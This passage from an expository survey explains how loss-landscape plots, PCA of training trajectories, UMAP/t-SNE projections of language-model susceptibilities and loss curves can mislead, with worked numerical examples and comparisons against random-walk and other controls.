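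The shape of a loss plot also depends on the direction plotted. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) plotted the loss along the direction in which training was about to move the weights. These slices grew sharper until the loss began to fall more slowly, around steps 4,096 to 8,192, and then flattened markedly. This can be consistent with Zhou and colleagues' widening slices, since a valley can become steeper along the path of training while its average curvature falls. But a reader who saw only one of the two sets of plots could easily misjudge the landscape as a whole.

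### Landscapes without a dataset

Physics-informed networks learn to satisfy an equation, such as one for heat flow, instead of matching a set of examples. Earlier studies often found their loss landscapes ill-conditioned, meaning far steeper in some directions than in others, which slows training. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard applied the full range of landscape methods, including line plots, random slices and Hessian eigenvalues, to two physics-informed problems. The landscapes appeared smooth, well-conditioned and convex near the solution, and two very different ways of writing the loss often gave similar landscapes.

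The difference may be partly because they built the boundary conditions, such as a fixed temperature at each end of a rod, into the network itself. Other researchers often add these conditions to the loss as a penalty, which changes the landscape. The result describes only the area near the solution, so training that starts far away could still pass through difficult regions.

In reinforcement learning, the loss landscape shifts during training because part of the network's target depends on its own current behaviour. In *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning Control Algorithms*, Liu, Guo and Gill (2026) froze the data and targets from one stage, usually the end of training, and plotted the loss for those. The resulting surface is well defined, but it is not the one the network was descending for most of training.

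### Counting basins instead of drawing them

Some researchers now replace the surface with a merge tree, a diagram that summarizes its minima and the passes between them and works in any number of dimensions. If water rose through the landscape, a pool would appear at each minimum, and two pools would join when the water reached the lowest pass between them. The merge tree shows which pools join and at what level. If the losses at five points in a row are 4, 1, 3, 2 and 4, pools appear at levels 1 and 2 and join at level 3, so the first pool is 2 deep and the second 1 deep when they join.

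Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026), in *Landscaper*, presented a program that draws these trees and reduces each to one number, the saddle-minimum average distance (SMAD):

SMAD = (1/*m*) · Σ (*pᵢ*/*R*) · (*wᵢ*/*N*)

Here *m* is the number of hollows, *pᵢ* the depth of hollow *i* below its pass, *R* the difference between the highest and lowest loss on the grid, *wᵢ* the number of grid points in hollow *i*, and *N* the number of points on the grid. In the example, *R* is 3. If each hollow has two of the five points, SMAD is ½ · (2/3 · 2/5 + 1/3 · 2/5) = 0.2. Lower values mean a smoother landscape.

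The program uses the directions with the largest Hessian eigenvalues instead of random ones, and it can use more than two. For some networks that predict chemical reactions, basins that looked separate with three directions were connected with five. As with mode connectivity, a barrier may appear only because the plot leaves out the path around it. However, extra directions take much more computation. A grid with 11 points per side has 121 points in two dimensions and 161,051 in five, so researchers have to space the points more widely. The grid could then miss a narrow ridge and make two separate basins look connected.

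SMAD can distinguish roughness from sharpness. Between steps 20,000 and 40,000 of one training run of MultiBERT, a language model, the largest Hessian eigenvalue rose from 5.5 to 24.1 while SMAD fell from 0.107 to 0.065. The valley had become steeper but had fewer or shallower side hollows. Describing a surface plot as "smooth" doesn't make clear which of these two properties is meant.

In the program's test on ResNet-20, skip connections lowered the average SMAD about 40-fold, from 0.0057 to 0.00015. But one or two very rough runs could account for most of this difference, because the values without skip connections had a standard deviation of 0.0098, larger than their average. Li and colleagues had seen hardly any effect at this depth. SMAD may have picked up something that they missed by eye, but the values for the individual runs would be needed to tell.

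It is also unsettled whether such numbers can predict generalization. For six versions of the reaction-predicting network, SMAD had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the error on a new kind of data, which is promising but based on few points. In another test, two network designs predicted ten properties of molecules, and SMAD showed no significant relationship with their accuracy. The sum of the Hessian eigenvalues did, with a rank correlation of −0.77. Chen, Hadler and colleagues took this to mean that less curved landscapes go with more accurate predictions, but their published figures indicate the opposite. The correlation is between the differences in curvature and the differences in error, so greater curvature went with smaller errors, and the more curved network was more accurate for six of the ten properties.

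## Plots of the path that weights take during training

A loss surface doesn't show the route training took across it. To plot the route, researchers save a series of checkpoints, treat each one as a point in weight space and join the points in order. Each point has as many coordinates as the network has weights, so researchers again have to choose two directions to plot.

Plotting the path of the weights along random directions shows almost none of their movement. Two random directions in a space with *n* dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about √(2/(π*n*)). For ResNet-56 this is 0.0009, so a random axis would show about a thousandth of the distance the weights had moved. When Li and colleagues plotted the path on two random axes, it appeared as a tiny scribble. When one axis ran from the starting weights to the final ones and the other was random, the path looked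 straight, but only because the random axis didn't show its bends.

They therefore used PCA, as a few earlier researchers had done. PCA finds the direction along which the checkpoints vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. For VGG-9, the first two directions accounted for between 40% and 90% of the variation. Li and colleagues concluded that training paths are very low-dimensional, and thought the wide, nearly convex bowls in their filter-normalized surfaces could explain this.

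### A walk with no preferred direction

As a control for such plots, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, calculated what PCA would show if training were replaced with a random walk. In a random walk, every step goes in a new random direction.

In a space with far more dimensions than the walk has steps, each step is almost exactly at right angles to all the earlier ones. A walk of three such steps is like following three edges of a cube from one corner to the opposite one. The table gives the position after each step and where it would appear in a PCA plot.

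| Steps taken | Position | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | −0.85 | 0.35 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 0.85 | 0.35 |

Although the walk uses all three dimensions equally, the first principal component holds 68% of the variance and the second holds 20%. The plotted walk looks like a neat U.

For a long walk, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that component *k* holds a share of

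6 / (π²*k*²).

The first component of a random walk therefore holds 61% of the variance and the second 15%, or 76% together. This is well inside the range Li and colleagues reported for training, so we can't conclude from a high share in two components that training is biased toward a few directions. Paths at the lower end of their range are less concentrated than a random walk.

### Why the curves are cosines

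Any direction that PCA can use here is a combination of the walk's steps. In the cube example, the first component combines the three steps in the proportions 0.5, 0.71 and 0.5. Each step adds its amount to the plotted point's coordinate, which rises steadily from −0.85 to 0.85. The second component uses −0.71, 0 and 0.71, so that coordinate goes down and comes back up.

PCA finds the mixtures that make the plotted point travel as far as possible. The best mixture has the same sign throughout, because then every step pushes the point the same way. The next component must be at right angles to the first, so its mixture changes sign once, and each later component adds another change. With *k* stretches of alternating sign, the point moves one way for only 1/*k* as long before it reverses, so it travels about 1/*k* as far and the variance is 1/*k*² as large. The sum of 1/*k*² over all *k* is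 π²/6, which gives the formula above. In a long walk the best mixtures are sine waves, and summing a sine wave step by step gives a cosine.

Plotting one cosine against another gives a Lissajous curve. For the first two components the curve is a parabola, because cos 2*φ* = 2 cos² *φ* − 1. The parabola turns halfway through the walk, although nothing special happened there. Someone who saw this curve for a real network might easily conclude that training had changed course.

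Repeating the experiment with another random seed would not expose the mistake. A second random walk would go in completely different directions, but PCA would compute new axes for it, and the plot would show the same parabola. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, its projections onto the PCA axes generally differed from the predicted cosines by less than the width of the plotted lines. The steps can follow almost any distribution, as long as they average zero and spread over many more dimensions than there are steps.

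Researchers in other fields have encountered the same effect. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein took their approach from a study of influenza evolution. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses a similar warning about PCA in neuroscience.

### How real training differs from a random walk

Training steps are not purely random, because they are meant to reduce the loss. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein therefore also studied a random walk on a bowl-shaped loss, where each step includes a pull towards the minimum proportional to the distance from it. In many dimensions, such a walk never settles at the minimum. If the pull is 1% of the distance per step, the walk behaves like a free random walk for about 50 steps and then wanders indefinitely at about seven step lengths from the minimum. If the bowl is steeper in some directions than in others, the flattest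 directions come to dominate the PCA plot.

They compared these walks with the training of two models: a linear classifier for CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50-v2, trained for 150,000 steps on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They recorded the weights at every step for 1,500 steps at the beginning, middle and end of training. ResNet-50-v2 has about 25 million weights, too many for PCA, so they first projected them onto 30,000 random directions. Projecting onto that many random directions preserves distances well, although projecting onto only one or two shows almost nothing about the path.

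In the middle of training, the ResNet's curves looked almost identical to those of a random walk. The later components also accounted for roughly the expected shares of the variance, but the first accounted for more than it would in a random walk, especially near the end. This suggests a random walk with drift, meaning that the weights also moved steadily in one direction. The drift shows up in the plot only as a slight outward turn at the two ends of the parabola.

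At first, the linear model moved in a more consistent direction than a random walk. By the middle of training, its shares after the first component were more even, as they would be for a walk that had reached its final distance from the minimum. Neither model matched a pure random walk, as shown by how far their shares departed from the control. The smooth curves provided no evidence of this difference.

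Some of the paths in Li and colleagues' plots had a kink where the researchers had lowered the step size. These kinks are harder to explain as an artefact, because a random walk's parabola turns at the midpoint of the recording, whereas the kinks coincided with a change that the researchers had made and could repeat at another time.

Drift can also be measured without a plot. The squared distance between the weights and an earlier checkpoint grows with the square of elapsed time (an exponent of 2) if the weights move in a straight line at constant speed, and in proportion to elapsed time (an exponent of 1) if they follow a random walk. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints. Between steps 120,000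 and 130,000, the exponent was between 0.83 and 1.1, close to that of a random walk.

The exponent for the models' outputs over the same period was only 0.15 to 0.33. Doubling the elapsed time roughly doubled the squared distance in weights but raised the squared distance in outputs by only 11% to 26%. A plot of the weights late in training can therefore show them moving far while the model's behaviour hardly changes.

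### A recent claim without the control

Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, calls the path of a 51-million-parameter transformer "overwhelmingly one-dimensional". In both training runs, the first component accounted for 78% to 81% of the movement in each of the transformer's eight blocks. Xu attributes this dominant direction, the "backbone", to the AdamW optimizer.

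Xu measured each checkpoint from the starting weights instead of subtracting the average checkpoint, which PCA normally does. Measured this way, a random walk has 8/π², or 81%, of its variation in the first component. Xu also tried scaling every displacement to the same length, which gave 71% for the first component and 12% for the second. A random walk with the same number of checkpoints gives roughly 70% and 13%.

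As further evidence that the direction is real, Xu reports that the total change over 200 steps had a cosine of up to 0.32 with the backbone, whereas gradients from single batches were almost at right angles to it. But PCA builds the backbone from those same 200-step changes, so even in a random walk, they would have cosines of up to about 0.2 or 0.27 with the backbone, depending on the scaling. New gradients would show no alignment because they weren't used to build it.

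The main directions from the first 4,000 steps and the last 6,000 had a cosine similarity of 0.32, which is a better sign of structure because a random walk would give almost zero. Weight decay might account for some of this overlap, since it pulls weights back along the path they took.

Runs with plain SGD, with or without momentum, had nearly 100% of their variation in one direction, so their paths really were close to straight lines. A straight path is not a sign that training went well, because these runs had learned very little. Even with momentum, the loss was about 5.1 after 4,000 steps, compared with 1.6 for AdamW.

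### A detour confirmed by the loss

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applied PCA to its models' predictions instead of their weights. Each input contained 16 examples, and each example gave eight numbers and a weighted sum of them plus some noise. The eight multipliers, called the task, were hidden from the model but stayed the same throughout an input, so the model could estimate them from earlier examples and predict the next result.

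The researchers trained 24 transformers on different numbers of tasks, ranging from one to 32,768 for 23 of them and unlimited for the last. A model can solve the problem either by memorizing the training tasks and working out which ones fit the examples, or by using ridge regression, a standard method of estimating the multipliers that also works for tasks the model has never seen.

Carroll and colleagues gave every checkpoint the same 512 inputs to get a list of 8,192 predictions from each. They ran PCA on the lists from all the models together, then marked where perfect memorization and perfect ridge regression would lie. Models trained on few tasks moved straight towards memorization, while those trained on 362 or more moved to ridge regression and stayed there. Models trained on an intermediate number of tasks first bent towards ridge regression, then turned towards memorization.

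PCA can produce a bend like this from a random walk. Carroll and colleagues warned about this, citing Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, and said they trusted the turning points only because the loss on new tasks was consistent with them. That loss is measured on different inputs and involves no projection. A model that switches from ridge regression to memorization should get better at new tasks and then worse, and models trained on 16 to 128 tasks did. The loss on new tasks was lowest at step 9,200 of 150,000 with 64 training tasks, and at step 14,700 with 128.

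Comparing the models provides further evidence. They all started from the same weights and had checkpoints at the same steps, so an artefact of the recording alone should have bent every path in much the same way. The researchers also checked which method each model was close to by measuring distances between the full lists of predictions.

The plot still depended on which checkpoints they included. They used 1,500 evenly spaced checkpoints and about 700 others, mostly from early in training. PCA counts every checkpoint equally, so the extra early checkpoints give early changes more influence on the axes. With only the evenly spaced checkpoints, the curves looked quite different.

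The two plotted components held 27.5% of the variance. This isn't directly comparable to the 76% for a single random walk, because 24 independent random walks would go in different directions, and two components would hold only about 7% of their combined variance. But the plot with the lower share supported the more specific finding, because Carroll and colleagues could say what its second axis meant and check that interpretation against another measurement.

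They explained the detour as a trade-off between simplicity and training loss. Ridge regression is the simpler solution when there are many tasks, but memorization eventually gives a lower loss. Their complexity estimates partly supported this. The estimated complexity of the memorizing solution rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression at around the number where the detour began. Above 32 tasks, however, the estimate unexpectedly stopped rising.

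### Several runs in one projection

A single path has no baseline, but several runs plotted on the same axes can be compared with one another. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, trained five networks from the same starting weights with the data in different orders, and also trained five copies of a network that had already completed ten passes through the data. Paths that spread apart in such a plot are weak evidence about learning, because independent random walks from one point would do the same. Paths that come together are much more informative, because random walks in a high-dimensional space almost never meet.

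An ordinary PCA plot can shorten the distances between points but never lengthen them. Two points that are far apart in the plot are at least as far apart in the full space, but two that touch may be far apart in a direction the plot leaves out. Researchers who think two paths have merged therefore need to measure the distance between them in the full space.

Runs with different starting weights are also hard to compare in weight space, because matching neurons can be in different positions. Networks of different sizes are hard to compare because they have different numbers of weights. Kishino and colleagues had to plot each Pythia model's weights separately, which made the positions and orientations of the paths arbitrary. Comparing the networks' predictions on a fixed set of inputs avoids these problems.

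*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, which varied in architecture, size, training method, starting weights and other factors. It represented each of 151,407 checkpoints by the network's predicted probabilities for all the training images. Three dimensions accounted for 76% of the structure in the distances between checkpoints, by a measure similar to PCA's share of variance.

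Thousands of independent random walks would not fit into three dimensions. But some agreement was inevitable, because every network starts with roughly equal probabilities for the ten classes and successful training moves it towards the same correct labels. The differences between paths are more informative. Mao and colleagues measured distances in the full space between networks that had made equal progress towards the correct labels. The paths grouped mainly by architecture and secondarily by training method, and different starting weights made little difference. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of similar design, but got further along it in the same number of steps. Networks that first learned random labels soon joined the usual path once they trained on the correct ones.

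Mao and colleagues made their plots with a variant of PCA in which distance along some axes counts negatively, so two networks can be far apart on the page and make almost the same predictions. Many of the fully trained networks appear far from the point that marks the correct labels, even though their measured distance from it is small.

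## A language model's development animated with UMAP

UMAP and t-SNE are widely used methods for drawing high-dimensional points on a page. They are designed to keep near neighbours near, even if this distorts other distances. Unlike PCA, they can lengthen the distances between points as well as shorten them. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used UMAP to follow a small language model through training. Each dot in their plots is a token in its context, placed according to how the parts of the model respond to it. By the end of training, the dots form a long striped body that they call the "rainbow serpent". A fin on its back led them to propose a previously unnoticed structure in the model.

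The model is a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers, each with eight attention heads and no MLP. Wang and colleagues visualized it at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900 of a 50,000-step training run.

### Sixteen numbers for each token

A dot's position depends on its token's susceptibilities, which measure whether each head helps or hinders the prediction of that token. Measuring this for one head involves making many small random changes to its weights. If the changes that raise the model's average loss the most also make a particular token much less likely, the head was probably helping to predict that token.

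The susceptibility of a head for a token is

χ = −Cov(*φ*, *ℓ* − *L*),

where *L* is the average loss over all the text, *ℓ* is the loss on this token, and *φ* is the rise in *L* when only this head's weights change. Cov is the covariance, the average product of two quantities' deviations from their own averages.

Suppose three changes to a head raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and *ℓ* − *L* for some token is then 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3. The deviations from the mean are −0.1, 0 and 0.1 for the rise in average loss, and −0.4, 0 and 0.4 for *ℓ* − *L*. The covariance is 0.08/3, so χ is about −0.027. A negative value means that the head supports the token, which Wang and colleagues call expression. If *ℓ* − *L* had instead been 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, χ would be +0.02. Damaging the head would then make the token more likely, so the head normally suppresses it.

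The random changes come from noisy training steps with a pull back towards the trained weights, which makes very harmful changes rare. Each token gets a list of 16 susceptibilities, one per head. Wang and colleagues computed these lists for 260,000 tokens from 13 collections of text, including computer code, court opinions and emails. They rescaled each head's values to the same average and spread, then ran UMAP.

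### How t-SNE and UMAP place the dots

t-SNE first turns distances into probabilities. If *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between points *i* and *j*, the probability that *i* has *j* as a neighbour is

*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*dᵢⱼ*²/2*σᵢ*²) / Σ*ₖ* exp(−*dᵢₖ*²/2*σᵢ*²).

The number *σᵢ* sets the size of the neighbourhood around point *i*. The program chooses it separately for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It then averages *p*(*j*|*i*) and *p*(*i*|*j*) to get one similarity for each pair. In the plot, the similarity of two dots is proportional to 1/(1 + distance²). The program moves the dots by gradient descent to bring these similarities closer to the original ones.

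UMAP also has two stages, which *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) describes as modelling relationships and then mapping them. It first builds a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer ones. It then arranges the graph on the page as if linked points attracted each other and unlinked points pushed each other away. If a cluster is missing from the drawing, either the layout failed to show it or the graph never contained it, in which case no layout can recover it.

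Because neighbourhoods adapt to each point, a tight group and a loose one can look equally dense. The gap between two groups also means little, since few links connect them. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proved that, however extreme a point in a large dataset is, t-SNE can't draw it much further from the rest than about 3.3 times the width of the rest. The paper also plotted financial data on 5,050 users, 50 of whom were committing fraud. PCA kept most of the fraudulent users apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with everyone else.

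### The same clusters from much weaker data

Bergam and colleagues also proved that nobody can tell from a t-SNE plot how strongly the data are clustered. Adding a constant *C* to every squared distance multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator of the formula above by exp(−*C*/2*σᵢ*²). The factor cancels, so the probabilities and the plot stay the same.

Four points in two pairs are enough to show the effect. The silhouette score in the table compares each point's average distance to the other points in its own cluster with its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 when the clusters are widely separated and 0 when they are not separated.

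| Data | Distance within a pair | Distance between pairs | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 99 added to every squared distance | 10 | 10.4 | 0.04 |

Real points can have the distances in the second row, because moving each point about 7 units along an extra dimension of its own adds 99 to the squared distance between every pair of points.

For any clustered dataset and any fraction *ε* between 0 and 1, there is another dataset with *ε* times the silhouette score and the same possible t-SNE plots. Even a perfectly clustered plot can therefore come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. Bergam and colleagues built such an "impostor" for measurements of 2,638 single cells, and its t-SNE plot was practically indistinguishable from the real one. UMAP placed the impostor's clusters differently but made them look just as distinct.

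Each of the impostor's points still has the same neighbours in the same order of distance, so its clusters are arguably real but faint. Ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can even be useful, because random noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to each one. A more serious problem is that when all the points are almost equally far apart, tiny adjustments to the distances can produce any plot that t-SNE can make.

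Biologists, who use such plots to sort cells into types, have argued about them for years. In *The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics* (2023), Chari and Pachter concluded that t-SNE and UMAP are unreliable for exploring data. According to Bergam and colleagues, the paper showed systematically that the plots heavily distort single-cell data and often misrepresent both neighbourhoods and clusters. Defenders reply that the plots preserve clusters well enough to suggest what to look at next. Other researchers have proved that t-SNE separates clusters that are far enough apart in the data, which supports this view. The two positions are compatible if biologists use the plots only to generate ideas and check each cluster in the original measurements.

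These methods don't always produce clusters. In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) used UMAP to plot activations from a network that decodes radio signals, and saw a continuous band ordered by signal quality. But when they ran UMAP before a clustering program, the results were too erratic to use.

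The serpent can't be a product of the impostor construction, which needs roughly as many dimensions as there are points. The serpent has 260,000 points in 16 dimensions, where at most 17 points can all be equally far apart. The other distortions could still affect the serpent.

### The length, the thickening and the fin

The serpent's long, thin shape comes from the data rather than from UMAP. The first principal component of the susceptibilities accounted for 98.81% of their variance at step 900 and 95.19% at the end. With 16 columns of independent random numbers, each component would account for about 6%, and the plot would have no long axis. All the heads have weights of the same sign in the first component, so nearly every head suppresses the tokens at one end of the serpent and expresses those at the other.

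The length is weak evidence of specialized structure, though, because it was most pronounced at step 900, before most of the model's known structure had formed. A token whose loss reacts strongly to any damage would also have large susceptibilities for all the heads, even if the heads did nothing in common. A plot of the untrained network would help show how much of the shape comes from learning.

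The stripes come from colours that the researchers assigned to eight kinds of token, such as word endings, numbers and spaces. UMAP did not use these categories, so the stripes mean that tokens of the same kind tend to have similar susceptibilities.

One stripe, along the serpent's belly, consists of tokens in repeated patterns, such as the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat". Transformers predict these with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. A bump in the loss curve often marks their formation. Earlier studies had located this model's induction heads and watched them form, mostly between steps 9,000 and 17,500. Over the same period, the serpent grew thicker and the repeated patterns separated from the word endings on its back. Among repeated-pattern tokens, the second component's share of the variance rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.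 This measurement doesn't involve UMAP, so the thickening is not an artefact of the drawing. Because the induction heads were already known, the researchers could use them to calibrate their interpretation before turning to an unfamiliar structure.

The fin was an unfamiliar structure, made up of spaces, line breaks and similar tokens that follow a run of other spacing tokens. On average, the runs are longer towards the fin's outer edge, and the longest in the sample had 665 tokens. At step 9,000, these tokens formed an island separate from the body, and by step 17,500 the island had joined the tail end.

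In a three-dimensional PCA plot the fin disappears, and its tokens form a dense clump inside the body. The first three components hold 98.4% of the variance, so whatever separates the fin is in the remaining 1.6%. A reader couldn't tell this from the UMAP plot, where the fin is one of the most prominent features. A difference this small can still be real, though. Wang and colleagues averaged each head's susceptibility for spacing tokens, without any projection, and found that the averages changed as the preceding run got longer.

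They also redrew the plots with the number of neighbours varied from 15 to the equivalent of about 8,000, and rejected any feature that did not appear in every plot. This guards against false clusters caused by neighbourhoods that are too small, but it doesn't replace a control plot of random data.

Three more training runs, with different starting weights and data order, produced similar bodies, all with a fin. The island appeared in only one of the three runs, so its separation from the body is not a regular stage of development, at least at the checkpoints compared.

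Wang and colleagues describe the fin as a structure for counting spaces, but they do not explain how the model would count. A model that only assigned a higher probability to another space after each one could also produce an ordered fin. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could give the model text in which the correct prediction depends on the exact number of spaces, then test whether ablating heads makes its predictions less accurate.

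### Retraining with different text

In *Patterning*, two of the same researchers, Wang and Murfet (2026), tested the fin by changing the training data. They replaced every run of spaces with a single space, or with a single line break if the run ended in a line break, and trained the model again. When they plotted the new model's susceptibilities on the original text, the tokens from the fin had moved towards the tail and spread out.

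The loss gives evidence independent of the plot. The retrained model did slightly worse than the original on ordinary text, but almost equally well on text without long runs of spaces. The original model had therefore learned something specific about these runs, though it could just as easily have learned to predict them confidently as to count them.

Wang and Murfet also tried to create a new fin by replacing about half of the closing curly brackets in the training text with runs of 1 to 50 brackets. The retrained model's plot did have a new fin, ordered by the number of preceding brackets. This evidence is weaker because they plotted the new model on the altered text, so both the model and the plotted tokens had changed. Plotting the original model on the altered text would show whether the fin appears without retraining.

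They tested the thickening more thoroughly. They used the second component to identify tokens in repeated patterns, then changed how much those tokens counted in training. They trained four models at each setting and measured induction heads with a standard score of how strongly a head attends to the right earlier token. The shares of variance are for the first of the four models at each setting.

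| Weight of repeated-pattern tokens | Share of variance in second component | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98% | Almost none |
| 1 (normal) | 2.96% | One, sometimes two |
| 2 | 2.88% | Formed earlier |
| 4 | 2.16% | Formed earlier, often three |

The experiment confirms that the second component picks out the right tokens, though it is unsurprising that a model fails to learn a pattern that doesn't count in training. The last row also shows that the serpent's thickness is a poor measure of how developed the circuit is, since the models with the most induction heads had a smaller share than normal models.

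In a very different setting, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to generate grids in which filled squares connect the bottom to the top (*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*). They used susceptibilities to predict that models would learn this rule better from sparser grids, and models retrained on more of these grids did learn it faster.

### Larger models without the serpent

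Later work on larger models relies less on UMAP. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and call their UMAP plot "purely illustrative". They found 510 clusters in the full space by linking each token to its nearest neighbours and looking for groups with few links to the outside. The clusters had themes such as exponents in formulas and closing tags in web pages, and 50.8% of them matched a feature that a sparse autoencoder had found in a related model. The same groups of tokens stayed together in susceptibilities from models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, while random groups did not. These results support the idea that tokens with similar roles have similar susceptibilities, but they do not test the spacing fin.

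*Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimated susceptibilities for a model with 9 billion parameters. At such sizes, the random changes to the weights may be a problem. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) found that standard settings of the same sampling method moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained model. That paper estimated a related quantity rather than susceptibilities, and the 3-million-parameter model may not have this problem. Still, anyone who draws a serpent for a large model should check how far the weights moved.

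### Frames that move on their own

Turning a series of UMAP plots into an animation adds another source of error. The t-SNE and UMAP objectives depend only on the distances between points, so rotating or mirroring a plot doesn't change its score. Fitting each checkpoint separately can therefore rotate the plot between frames. A quarter turn moves a point from (3, 4) to (−4, 3), about 7 units away, even if the model hasn't changed. Wang and colleagues put an arrow from tail to head in each frame, which helps readers of still images, but viewers of an animation would see the whole body rotate and might mistake this for learning.

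An animator can remove such turns by rotating or flipping each frame to bring its dots as close as possible to their positions in the previous one, which leaves every distance within the frame unchanged. This doesn't help with groups that have few links between them, such as the island of spacing tokens at step 9,000, because the program can place them almost anywhere relative to each other. Starting each layout from the previous frame's positions makes the motion steadier, but it can keep dots in positions that no longer fit the data and make a sudden change look gradual.

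A simple control is to fit UMAP to the same checkpoint several times with different random seeds and animate the results. All the movement in that animation comes from UMAP, so only larger movements between different checkpoints could be evidence that the model changed.

Animation software also creates the smooth motion between checkpoints by interpolation. Wang and colleagues have no plot between steps 17,500 and 49,900, so a dot moving over that interval would pass through positions nobody measured. Because they rescaled the susceptibilities to a standard spread before plotting, the serpent can't show that most susceptibilities started small and grew during training. They also published a line graph of the averages, which shows this growth and avoids the problem of orientation.

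## Training curves and sudden jumps

The simplest way to visualize training is to plot one number, usually the loss, against time. This involves no projection, so it avoids the distortions of PCA and UMAP. But a loss curve averages over a lot of text, and the shape of any such curve depends on the choice of score and axes.

### A bump that marked a new mechanism

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. The loss fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly, except for a small bump between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, where it briefly fell faster again. Only the one-layer models had no bump.

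During the same period, the models suddenly got better at using earlier text, an ability called in-context learning. A language model's loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Olsson and colleagues measured how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 before the bump and stayed at about 0.4 after it. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

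Induction heads also formed in this period. The first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, which Olsson and colleagues used as a test, shows how they work. The model reads "Dursleys" as several tokens, including "urs" and "leys". One attention head copies information about each token into the token after it, so the information stored at "leys" includes the fact that it followed "urs". When "urs" appears again, an induction head in a later layer uses this information to find "leys" and raise the predicted probability that it comes next. During the bump, the model got much better at predicting this "leys". It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

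Olsson and colleagues gave six kinds of evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning and rated the strength of each. The table gives their ratings for the claim that the heads contribute at all.

| Evidence | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| The heads and the improvement appear together | Medium | Medium |
| A change to the architecture shifts both in the same way | Medium | Weak |
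| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Not tested |
| Some of the heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Not used | Plausible |
| The weights explain how the heads work | Strong | Medium |
| Large models resemble small ones on these measures | Not applicable | By analogy |

The researchers tested a prediction by changing the architecture. An induction head normally depends on a head in an earlier layer, which a one-layer model doesn't have. They altered the attention layers so that a head could match on the previous token by itself. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than before. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

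For large models, the researchers had no ablations and only 15 checkpoints, so two changes could easily seem simultaneous. They also suggested that the bump might mark the point where models learn to combine layers in general, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. The evidence that the heads account for *most* in-context learning is therefore strong only for small models without MLPs.

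*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found a similar change in a small transformer that had to label items using examples in its input. The model first learned to guess between the two labels it had been shown. Then its loss suddenly dropped almost to zero as induction heads formed in the second layer. After training, cutting the first layer's direct route to the output lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so the model did not depend on that route to solve the task.

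### A jump made by the score

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) drew attention to jumps that appear as model size increases, rather than over training time. On many tasks, small models scored no better than chance, but scores rose sharply beyond some size. Each point in these plots is a separate model, and the line between two points passes through sizes that nobody trained.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of the jumps came from the choice of score. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets a whole answer of *L* tokens right with probability *pᴸ*. The table shows three models on a ten-token answer.

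| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The first step raises the chance of getting each token right by 0.3 and the second by only 0.15, but the score for complete answers rises by 0.11 in the first step and by 0.49 in the second. A small test makes the contrast look even sharper, because on 100 questions the weakest model would score exactly zero about nine times in ten and appear to have no ability.

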